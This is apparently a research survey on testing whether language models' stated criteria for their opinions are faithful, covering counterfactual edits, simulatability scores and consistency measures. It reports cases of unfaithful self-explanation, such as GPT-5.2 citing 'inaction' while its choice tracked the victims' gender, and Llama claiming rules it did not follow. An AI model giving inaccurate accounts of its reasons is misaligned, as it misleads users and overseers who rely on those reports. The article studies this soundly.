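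The edit also changes more than autonomy, since Nina is paid for her deliveries and not for driving home. In a second case, with no job involved, Nina's aunt tells her to take off her shoes, either in Nina's own flat or in the aunt's. If the model is more willing to let Nina refuse in her own flat, pay can't explain the difference. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise varied gender in several ways, including through names, pronouns and explicit labels.

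A language model can help draft the cases. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a helper model for the current value of each concept and one possible alternative. For Nina's journey, the helper model might return "icy" and "clear". A person should still check that each edit changes the intended fact and nothing else important.

The answers about Nina don't directly explain the model's stance on the general statement. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes earlier evidence that the values models endorse in the abstract often don't match their choices in concrete cases. The match improved when models could give a neutral answer to the abstract questions, but collapsed when they could also give one in the concrete cases, because many models then answered "depends" every time. So it seems best to let the model answer "none" to the general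 statement but require it to choose in the concrete cases.

The researcher should also ask the model for its criteria on each case. Editing the facts of a case then directly tests whether those criteria influence the answer given with them. To find out whether the model applies autonomy as a standard more generally, which would make it a likely reason for the model's stance on the statement, the researcher needs perhaps ten varied cases in which people receive orders.

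### Randomness, wording and unnatural edits

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of this kind are unsuitable for language models. Part of the problem is that answers vary randomly between runs, so a model that answers no once and yes after an edit might have answered yes to the original on a second try. The solution is to compare the share of yes answers over many runs of each version. With 50 runs of each version and shares near one half, chance can easily produce a difference of almost 20 percentage points, compared with about 10 for 200 runs. An effect of 5 to 15 points would be hard to detect in a single case, so Sauter and Schirmer averaged over more than a hundred cases and collected 60 answers to each version, covering three wordings of the question and both orders of the options.

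More runs don't remove prompt sensitivity, because a model may react to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical questions, and the model's answers changed 14.9% of the time. Merely rewording a sentence changed the answers 14.1% of the time, so the 14.9% figure is weak evidence of a hidden influence of gender.

They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many words but keeps the meaning. When they applied this to an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Under the same comparison, models still showed a clear gender bias when they guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

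Matton and colleagues' formula compares edited questions only with the original, so some of the influence it measures may be ordinary sensitivity to wording. Their nursing example is harder to explain this way, because GPT-3.5 favored the woman both when she was B and when she was A. For Nina's case, a suitable control would be "Nina is a van driver at a bakery", with everything else unchanged.

For opinions, sensitivity to wording is also a finding in itself. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) points out that moral questions have no agreed correct answer, so researchers can't treat every shift in stance as an error. If paraphrasing the case changes the stance as much as removing autonomy from it does, the wording is an influence that the stated criteria omit, and probably one that no model would list.

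Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that edited text can be unnatural. The model may refuse to answer, or it may react to patterns typical of machine-written text. Edits between two ordinary situations, like an icy road and a clear one, reduce this risk, as does having the same writer produce both versions. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adds a useful control for images by running the original through the editing software without changing its content. For text, a helper model could rewrite the case while keeping all the facts.

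Some edits will still be wrong. In the image study, a manual check of 141 examples found that 87.9% of the edits and their descriptions were correct, and that in 92.2% of the examples the program had correctly judged whether the explanation mentioned the change. If a test finds omitted influences in only 5% of cases, errors like these could account for all of them, so someone should read those cases before reporting the result.

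A model may ignore the edited text and rely on what it learned in training, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite models that still predict a text's sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses it. Similarly, a model might tell Nina to refuse even when the road is clear because it treats all mountain roads as dangerous. "Safety" would then be a real reason for the stance, even though the edit had no effect. Stating in the case that the road is clear, dry and well lit doesn't guarantee that the model will treat it as safe.

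With all these controls, testing four versions of one case and a paraphrase of each, at 200 runs apiece, takes 1,600 model calls. The stated criteria can help researchers decide which edits to test first. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge whether two database records describe the same thing. The models' explanations were unstable and only weakly faithful, but using them to choose which features to edit first cut the cost of finding good explanations by up to a factor of ten. Researchers who can't run even that many calls can skip the edits and check whether the criteria help a reader predict the model's other answers.

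## Testing criteria by predicting the model's other choices

Suppose a model answers that Nina shouldn't take the icy mountain road home, even though her boss at the bakery told her to. A reader has to guess what the model will answer about Ravi, a courier whose manager tells him to wear a tie at work. The answer about Nina doesn't help much by itself, because the model might object only to dangerous orders or to any order from a boss. If the model also gave "safety, against" as its only criterion, the reader can guess that it will tell Ravi to wear the tie.

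If the stated criteria are the real ones, someone who knows them should predict the model's answers to similar cases better than someone who doesn't. Researchers call this property *simulatability*. This test is stricter than editing a single case, because a criterion such as "safety" has to work as a standard across cases, not just influence one answer.

Successful prediction is weaker evidence about causes, though. Dangerous orders are usually unpleasant as well, so "discomfort" might predict the model's answers almost as well as "safety", even if only the danger influences them. A true criterion can also fail the test. Most readers would already expect a model to object to icy roads, so the word "safety" may not improve their predictions.

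### Measuring the gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a score. A *predictor*, in their case another language model, sees a case, the tested model's answer to it, and a second case that differs slightly. It guesses the tested model's answer to the second case, once without the tested model's explanation and once with it. The *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG) compares the predictor's accuracy *A* under the two conditions:

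$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise the accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = \frac{0.09}{0.30} = 0.30$$

The explanations closed 30% of the gap between the predictor's original accuracy and perfect prediction. A rise from 90% to 93% would also score 30%, because there was less room to improve. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

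No explanation can close the whole gap if the tested model's answers vary from run to run. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by repeatedly asking them the same questions. A predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have scored 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both actual scores were about 35%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

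The score also depends on the predictor, even after the accuracy gain is divided by the remaining gap to 100%. Three of the five predictors started at 65% to 68% accuracy and gained 11 or 12 points from the explanations. The two stronger ones started at 78% to 79% and gained about 5. The normalized gain was therefore about a third for the weaker predictors and just under a quarter for the stronger ones.

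Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that people also predicted a "robot's" answers to follow-up questions on general knowledge better after reading its explanations. Model judges improved too, by about 31 percentage points on average for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. The gains varied a lot with how the researchers constructed the follow-up questions. Scores are therefore hard to compare when the predictors and test cases differ.

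### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of cases

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including some of the best available at the time, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The cases came from seven existing datasets. In six of them, the model had to predict something about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon quit. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas in which a car will kill one of two groups.

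For each case, the researchers looked for another case in the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. This gave 1,000 pairs per dataset. Because the second case was usually a real record, its details were likely to be consistent with each other.

Every model's explanations helped. The normalized gains ran from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also a small model. These are the results for some of the others:

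| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Explanations with every predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

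Larger Qwen models consistently did better, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users predicted better than the reasoning that came before the answer, although the reasoning was more than five times as long. This is mildly encouraging for short criteria, since it shows that a shorter text can help a predictor more than a longer one.

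The results by dataset are less encouraging. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, which are the closest of the seven datasets to contested opinions. On the dilemmas, all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative gains. Gemma 3 12B's gain was −30.4%, so predictors would have done much better without its explanations.

Mayne and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from differences between datasets, which vary in difficulty and in the kinds of features they contain. They also say the low score fits earlier evidence from Matton and colleagues that models are less faithful on ethical issues. That fit seems doubtful, since all three models in the earlier experiment scored higher for faithfulness on social bias questions than on medical ones.

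### A rule that failed when the victims changed

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, which Mayne and colleagues define as all five predictors guessing wrong after reading the explanation. These figures probably overstate the harm a little, because they include cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to continue. It explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

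"Inaction" was a plausible criterion for the first answer, and anyone who believed it would have predicted that the car would go straight both times. But the car swerved in the second case, which changed only the victims' gender. The men died both times, so "spare the women" would have predicted both answers.

Each model answered each case only once, so the switch could have been due to chance. But Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much the same way on the same dilemma, which makes that less likely.

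Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly struggle to describe how they use the features most relevant to the task. Hidden bias doesn't seem to be behind most of the misleading explanations. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled predictors more often if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. If that conclusion is right, models may have the most trouble describing how they use the criteria that an opinion depends on, such as how much danger justifies disobeying an order.

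### The case against tricking the model

Many older tests of faithfulness, including the one by Turpin and colleagues, plant a hint in the prompt and work only if the hint changes the model's answer. As models improve, hints change fewer of their answers, which leaves fewer cases to examine. Tests that look for mistakes in a model's reasoning have the same problem, because better models make fewer mistakes. Mayne and colleagues call this the *vanishing signal problem*. Tests that compare pairs of similar cases avoid it, since even a perfect model should give different answers when the relevant facts differ.

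They also criticise tests that edit a case, because changing one feature at a time can't show whether an explanation captures how features work together. Like Herrewijnen and colleagues, they worry about unnatural edits. When they applied an earlier editing method to breast cancer records, some of the resulting records were medically inconsistent.

The argument about hints seems right, and other evidence supports it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method for training models to explain themselves that gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Good results with hints may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model explains its other answers.

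But single edits are still necessary. If two patients differ in both age and chest pain, a correct prediction doesn't show which difference mattered. The GPT-5.2 example is clear because only the genders changed.

Tests on similar cases also don't show what happens when a model has a reason to hide something. A model has little reason to hide that a patient's chest pain affected its answer, for example. Mayne and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how faithfulness in such harmless settings relates to faithfulness when a model might have an incentive to conceal its reasoning. Opinions may fall somewhere in between, because training may teach a model that some reasons for a stance on religion or immigration are more acceptable than others.

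### Is the model's own explanation special?

Predictors might do better with any sensible explanation of an answer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with own explanations | Gain with other models' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
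| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations worked better in every family. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside model lacks. The Gemma models don't reason before answering, so their advantage can't come from having seen such reasoning.

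The advantage is small, however, since 88% to 95% of each family's gain remained when a different model wrote the explanation. One reason may be that the predictors expected too much change. Without explanations, they predicted a different answer in 17% to 39% of the pairs where the tested model had kept its answer. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%. An explanation from almost any model could probably correct some of that error by making the original answer seem well founded.

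In one pair of cases, a model's own explanation helped predict its second answer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on the employee's short time at the company, while Claude mentioned low pay, an entry-level job, age and education. In the second case, the employee had been there longer and was better educated, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors guessed a model's answer correctly when they had its own explanation and wrongly when they had the other model's. A single criterion could have been enough here, because "tenure" and "salary" point to different answers.

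On moral dilemmas, though, the advantage of a model's own explanation was only 0.9 points. If the same is true of opinions, a reader may learn hardly anything more from a model's own criteria than from another model's.

### What counts as self-knowledge

Other experiments on self-knowledge have produced conflicting results. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that leading models predict their own behaviour better than other models can predict it, but Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage after training.

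Karvonen and colleagues edited real users' requests to find out what had caused models to respond unexpectedly. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. They then trained models to say whether a particular edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved, even on kinds of requests that weren't in the training data, but other models trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well.

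The disagreement may be partly due to the different tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is possible for some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable. In one experiment it mentions, models judged the randomness setting used to generate their own output no better than the setting used for other models' output.

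*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a stricter standard for introspection. A model's report must depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input, and the model must represent those states as its own. The paper re-examines experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the models may not have used any knowledge of their activations.

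A criterion can be useful without meeting this standard. GPT-5.2 might write "tenure" because the same associations that made it predict a resignation also make the word likely in an explanation. The criterion would still help a reader predict what GPT-5.2 does next, even though it didn't come from introspection. A good score on a prediction test therefore doesn't prove that a model has introspected.

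Training can also make a model more predictable by changing its behaviour. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) worked with Llama 3.1 8B, which claimed that it would not respond to requests involving stereotypes or discrimination but then agreed to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. They trained it in two ways, both of which rewarded a match between its stated rules and its behaviour. When the training changed the rules, an outside model's success at predicting refusals from them rose from 36% to 92%. When the training changed the behaviour instead, Llama's failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%.

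A developer could train a model either to list the criteria it already applies or to apply the criteria it lists. Both would improve the prediction score, but only the first would help explain the opinions the model gave before training.

### Recovering weights from choices

The tests so far show only whether a criterion helps predict a model's choices. But safety and autonomy can both influence those choices, one much more than the other, and a reader needs to know the difference whenever the two conflict. Researchers can estimate the weight of each criterion from the model's choices, using the kind of equation that Freedman and Toni fitted to choices between drugs.

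Imagine a model that chooses between two flats. When one flat is a step larger and they are otherwise equal, the model picks the larger one 95% of the time. The equation then gives size a weight of

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.9$$

When the larger flat is also one step noisier, the model picks it only 80% of the time. The logarithm falls to

$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} \approx 1.4$$

Quiet must account for the difference, so its weight is about 1.5, roughly half that of size. A *logistic regression* estimates the weights of all the attributes at once by finding the set that makes the observed choices most probable. It works even if no two flats in the data differ in only one respect, but the attributes must vary separately. If larger flats were always quieter, we couldn't tell from any number of choices whether the model preferred size or quiet.

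Freedman and Toni tested whether weights recovered in this way explain a model's choices better than the attribute the model names. They looked at 314 cases in which the equation identified a different attribute as the main driver than the one the model named. Removing the equation's attribute changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model named.

Models more often named a different attribute from the equation's top one when the equation's top two contributed almost equally. The disagreement rate was 42% in the quarter of cases where the top two were closest and 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Naming safety when safety and efficacy matter almost equally is a much smaller mistake than naming it when efficacy clearly decided the choice, so a test of ranked criteria should penalize the first mistake less.

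### Reported weights and actual weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models how much weight they gave each criterion. A model could answer correctly by guessing. Most people like high ceilings, so a model that reports a preference for them will often be right even if its report isn't based on how it makes choices.

The researchers avoided this by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini arbitrary preferences. They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat and Thor shopping for a refrigerator, and gave each one random weights for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained the models on 50 choices by each chooser without revealing the weights. The models' new choices followed the random weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.

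In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute when choosing for Macbeth and the others. The reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had never seen the choices, the correlations were close to chance, at 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense therefore doesn't explain the result, and the models couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading their choices, which were in other conversations.

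The second experiment trained the models on correct reports for half of the choosers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, compared with about 0.80 for the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people. The share of the variation in the actual weights that the reports account for, which is the square of the correlation, rose from roughly a quarter to a little over half.

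The third experiment is the most relevant to criteria, because it used preferences that nobody had trained into the models. The researchers invented 100 new choosers, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, and had the models choose for each one. Before the models were trained to report their weights, their reported weights correlated with their actual ones at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o mini. After the training, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.70.

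But common sense could again be the explanation. The models' assumptions about Jean Valjean presumably resemble everyone else's, so another model might have guessed the weights just as well. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test that. The preferences also belonged to imagined choosers and weren't necessarily the models' own.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to have shown introspection. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences without introspecting. Singh and colleagues say the experiment has strong controls but stress the same limitation.

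These results suggest that the ranking of criteria in a tagged opinion is probably informative but contains a good deal of error. Ranking "safety" above "autonomy" is much simpler than giving five numbers between −100 and 100, so it should be easier to get right. But flats have the same measurable attributes in every choice, while autonomy can mean one thing in a case about a bakery driver and something quite different in a case about a patient who refuses treatment.

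### What people say they want

People's stated priorities have similar problems. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who rated how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. These people then talked to AI models and rated 29,347 responses on a 100-point scale.

Length was more strongly associated with the ratings than any other feature, although the survey never asked about it. Among responses to the same prompt, a response one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher, with the other measured features held equal. People also tended to see longer responses as more factual. Someone who says "I chose it because it was factual" may therefore be describing an honest impression that length helped to create.

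Whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the qualities. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority didn't clearly reward the text features meant to represent it, such as names and numbers for factuality. But they gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people had perceived as strong on that quality. Similarly, an experimenter who measures "safety" by counting warnings might wrongly conclude that safety didn't influence a model's choices, because the count is a poor measure of safety.

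People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, but how they ranked the seven qualities didn't predict that weight.

Information about what each person wanted did not help much in predicting their individual choices. Without it, a general statistical model correctly predicted which of two responses a person would rate higher 65.8% of the time. Adding people's stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy. Their written feedback was the most useful personal information, but it added only 0.13 percentage points, or about 0.4% of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy, compared with 1.11 points from using a better general model.

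These ratings concern chatbot responses from 2023, and people may know their reasons for an opinion better than their reasons for liking a paragraph. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that a list of broad values describes what someone will choose, and to ask models for more concrete criteria. "Risk of an accident" is easier to apply to a new case than "safety", but it applies to fewer cases, so a prompt could ask for one broad criterion and the fact in the case that made it relevant.

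### An experiment for short criteria

All of this evidence comes from full explanations, numerical weights or people. Finding out what a few keywords add would take an experiment in which the predictors always see the first case and the model's stance on it, but differ in what else they see. The percentages below are invented to show how to read the results:

| What else the predictor sees | Accuracy | Normalized gain |
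|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | – |
| Criteria from another model with the same stance | 74% | 13% |
| The model's own criteria | 75% | 17% |
| The model's own written reason, without the criteria | 79% | 30% |

In this example, the model's own criteria improve predictions by five points, but another model's criteria would have given four of those, so only one point reflects anything specific to the model. The written reason helps considerably more, so shortening it to keywords loses almost half of the useful information.

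If the criteria predicted the model's other choices as well as the reason did, an auditor could collect only the keywords. If only the reason helped, the model might be choosing poor keywords, or readers might need a sentence to work out how "family" bears on the case.

A researcher could write a few hundred cases about people who receive orders, varying facts such as the danger, whose business the order concerns and who gives it, and then pair cases that differ in two or three of these facts. The model's answer should change in about half of the pairs. If it rarely changed, a predictor could usually be right by always guessing that it would stay the same. Reporting results for the changed and unchanged pairs separately would also help, because an explanation that merely persuades predictors to expect no change will make them more accurate on the unchanged pairs and less accurate on the changed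 ones.

The criteria and the written reason should come from the same response, so that they explain the same answer. The other model should give the same number of criteria as the tested model, since a longer list might improve predictions just by containing more information. The other model should also come from a different family than the tested model, and the predictors from a third family, because Gemma 3 27B seemed to favour explanations by Gemma models as a predictor in Mayne and colleagues' experiment.

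The differences may be small, so the experiment has to be fairly large. Suppose that a predictor is right with one set of criteria and wrong with the other in 10% of pairs. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of pairs. For a one-point difference to be twice its standard error, the experiment needs about 4,000 pairs, and more than that to detect such a difference reliably. That is well within reach, given that Mayne and colleagues used 7,000.

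Nobody appears to have run this experiment on opinions. The nearest is a second study by the same pair who tested human predictors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several kinds of explanation on 1,204 pairs of reading comprehension questions. Three small models answered the questions, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers. These are the changes in how often its predictions exactly matched:

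| Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most influential single words | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most influential sentences | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Single words were practically useless for prediction, but this may not hold for keywords that a model gives as its own criteria. A separate program chose the single words from the passage by testing which ones influenced the answer. The questions in each pair were also about different things. A word that mattered for the date of a battle has little bearing on who led the army, while "safety" could matter in every case about orders.

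Hong and Roth also gave the predictor one model's step-by-step reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama 3 8B's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. As in Mayne and colleagues' results, most of the benefit came from information about the task that wasn't specific to one model.

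A model's own criteria for opinions will therefore probably help a little in predicting its other choices, and another model's criteria will probably help almost as much. The gains on moral dilemmas were small, so a large benefit is unlikely. Newer and stronger predictors may already predict most stances from the case alone, in which case the criteria would add even less. Like the earlier tests, the experiment should use only cases where the model gives the same answer in nearly every run.

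## Measuring consistency across related statements

Anyone who uses "autonomy" to predict a model's other answers assumes that the model treats autonomy similarly across statements. A researcher can check this by asking several related questions and comparing the answers. The results are easy to misread because a changed answer is a fault in some comparisons and sensible in others.

### What should stay the same

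| What changes | The stance should | The criteria should |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same prompt again) | Stay the same, apart from chance | Stay the same, apart from chance |
| The wording | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| The statement becomes its opposite | Not be "agree" both times | Switch between "for" and "against" |
| The subject, with the same criterion at stake | Depend on the other criteria too | Still include the shared one, if it matters enough |
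| The length of the answer | Stay the same | Be prominent in the longer answer |
| Reasoning on or off | Change only if the reasoning turns up something new | Change for the same reason |

A model can't sensibly agree with both an opinion and its negation, such as "People should do what they are told" and "People should not do what they are told". But it can disagree with both, because whether people should obey may depend on what they are told to do.

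Consistency is simpler to measure for factual claims, since the probabilities of a claim and its opposite should sum to 1. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) asked for the two probabilities in separate calls. On 48 real fact-checking claims, Qwen3-4B's answers summed to 1.19 on average, so it tended to favour whichever version was in the prompt. In a controlled test of three small models, switching to the opposite claim caused two to ten times as much inconsistency as paraphrasing did. A researcher who tests only paraphrases would miss this. If a model has the same tendency with opinions, it will agree too often and then supply criteria for agreeing.

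Consistency is hardest to judge across related statements. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) expected similar answers to questions on the same topic, but noted that someone might oppose euthanasia morally and not legally. On their scale from 0 (perfectly consistent) to about 0.46 (maximally inconsistent), 84 people averaged 0.29 across related questions and Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19. Requiring perfect consistency from a model would therefore hold it to a standard that people don't meet.

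### Scoring stances and criteria separately

For repeated runs of one prompt, a simple score for stances uses entropy, which measures how evenly the answers split. If *p* is the share of runs that agree, the score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)}{\log 2}$$

The score is 1 when every run gives the same stance and 0 when the runs split evenly. A little disagreement lowers it sharply, to 0.53 when 18 of 20 runs give the same stance. To compare a statement with its paraphrase, it is usually enough to take the difference between the shares of runs that agree with each.

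Criteria come in lists, so they need a measure of overlap. The usual one is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of criteria that two lists share by the number of different criteria in both lists together. For {autonomy, privacy, trust} and {autonomy, safety}, it is

$$J = \frac{|\{\text{autonomy}\}|}{|\{\text{autonomy, privacy, trust, safety}\}|} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The researcher should merge synonyms before comparing lists, or "freedom" and "autonomy" will count as a disagreement. Differences in the lists' lengths also limit how much they can overlap. A list of two criteria can't overlap with a list of three by more than 2/3, even if the model only left one out.

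Suppose a model lists its criteria for a statement and for a paraphrase of it, and the two lists overlap by 0.25. Judging the effect of the rewording requires comparing this figure with the average overlap between repeated runs of the original statement. If that average is 0.30, the rewording made almost no difference, whereas an average of 0.90 would mean it made a large one.

Low baselines can easily arise. Imagine that six considerations matter equally to a model and that it names any three of them at random. Two runs of the same prompt will then share no criteria 5% of the time, one 45% of the time, two 45% of the time and all three 5% of the time. The average overlap is

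$$0.05 \times 0 + 0.45 \times \tfrac{1}{5} + 0.45 \times \tfrac{2}{4} + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.37$$

Each model needs its own baseline for consistency across repeated runs. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models made the same persuasion judgements three times. Agreement beyond chance was between 0.74 and 0.90 for seven of them but 0.44 for MiniMax-M2.5, which gave the same answer in all three runs only 58.5% of the time.

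The overlap between unrelated statements is also worth measuring, because a model that lists "respect" for everything will have similar criteria for a statement about privacy and one about homework, not just for two statements about privacy.

If a model agrees with a statement in some runs and disagrees in others, its criteria will differ for that reason alone. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing explanations only among runs that reached the most common answer. The same restriction works for criteria.

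A model's verdicts can be much more consistent than the reasons it cites for them. *The Stability Trap* (2026) examines models that check whether a text follows instructions. Their verdicts were more than 99% stable across repeated trials, but their cited reasons were only about 19% to 35% stable when the evidence was spread through the text or open to interpretation. Humans and models can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. In one set of moral judgements in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), people chose keeping promises more often than any other principle. Models chose it much less often than people did, and favoured the principles of harm, respectfulness and justice.

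### Rewording and reasoning in newer models

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each model gave a verdict and chose the ethical framework behind it from six options, such as "utilitarian" or "care ethics". Each model answered every scenario three times with reasoning off and three times with it on, or at the nearest available settings.

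Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of the ten pairs, whether reasoning was on or off. This is encouraging, but with only ten pairs, a score of nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

Turning reasoning on changed the majority verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini 3 Flash, and in up to 9% for Qwen3.5. The chosen framework changed more often in every model, from 9% of scenarios for Claude to 19% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Madur concludes that reasoning relabels the rationale more often than it changes the verdict.

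In the baseline of three identical calls, the verdict varied in 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios and the framework in 4 to 22, depending on the model and setting. These figures aren't directly comparable with the changes in majority answers, but they suggest that a good part of the relabelling would have happened anyway. Comparing two batches of three runs with the same setting would show how much.

Claude's stability may only mean that it hardly reasoned, since it used 33 reasoning tokens per answer on average and Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Freely worded criteria would probably vary more than the six broad frameworks, which are easier to repeat.

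### Contradictions between moral answers

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for logical conflicts between a model's answers. For each of four scenarios, they wrote a set of three prompts in the style of each of three moral theories: deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by outcomes; and virtue ethics, which looks at character. Three small open models answered the prompts. Gemini-based agents and human annotators then translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers compared the three answers within each set.

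The paper's headline contradiction rate of up to 78% is based on 7 of 9 pairs, all from one scenario under one theory. Over the whole experiment, the tables show conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, or about 18%.

Even 18% is hard to interpret, because the prompts in a set were not neutral paraphrases. In the scenario behind the 78%, someone tells their mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at the grocery store. One prompt describes this lie as violating a universal duty to tell the truth. Another describes telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. Both contain the question "Is this morally correct?", but they favor different sides, and "this" refers to lying in the first and to telling the truth in the second.

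Arguments like these can shift a stance by themselves. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, had four older models respond to 62 political statements on a scale from −2 to 2. Their stances were fairly steady over ten runs with paraphrased prompts. Adding an argument for or against the statement moved the stances by about 0.5 to 1.4 points on average, mostly towards the side the argument supported.

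Some of the contradictions are also rather weak. In one example, Llama's first answer was that the morality of the lie depends on motivations and consequences. Its second was that the morality depends on weighing honesty against unnecessary harm and long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because one answer describes what the decision depends on and the other states an obligation. Most readers would probably see the same view put in two ways. An example about library funding is closer to a real conflict, because spreading the money evenly is an obligation in one answer, while in another, favouring busy branches could be justified.

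Criteria would make it easier to compare a model's answers to related statements. If a model lists "honesty" and "harm" in both answers, with the same "for" and "against" labels, the two answers are probably consistent, even if their wording differs.

### Does a model rank its criteria?

A model that puts safety above autonomy and autonomy above loyalty should also put safety above loyalty. This property is called *transitivity*, and without it no single ranking can describe the model's choices.

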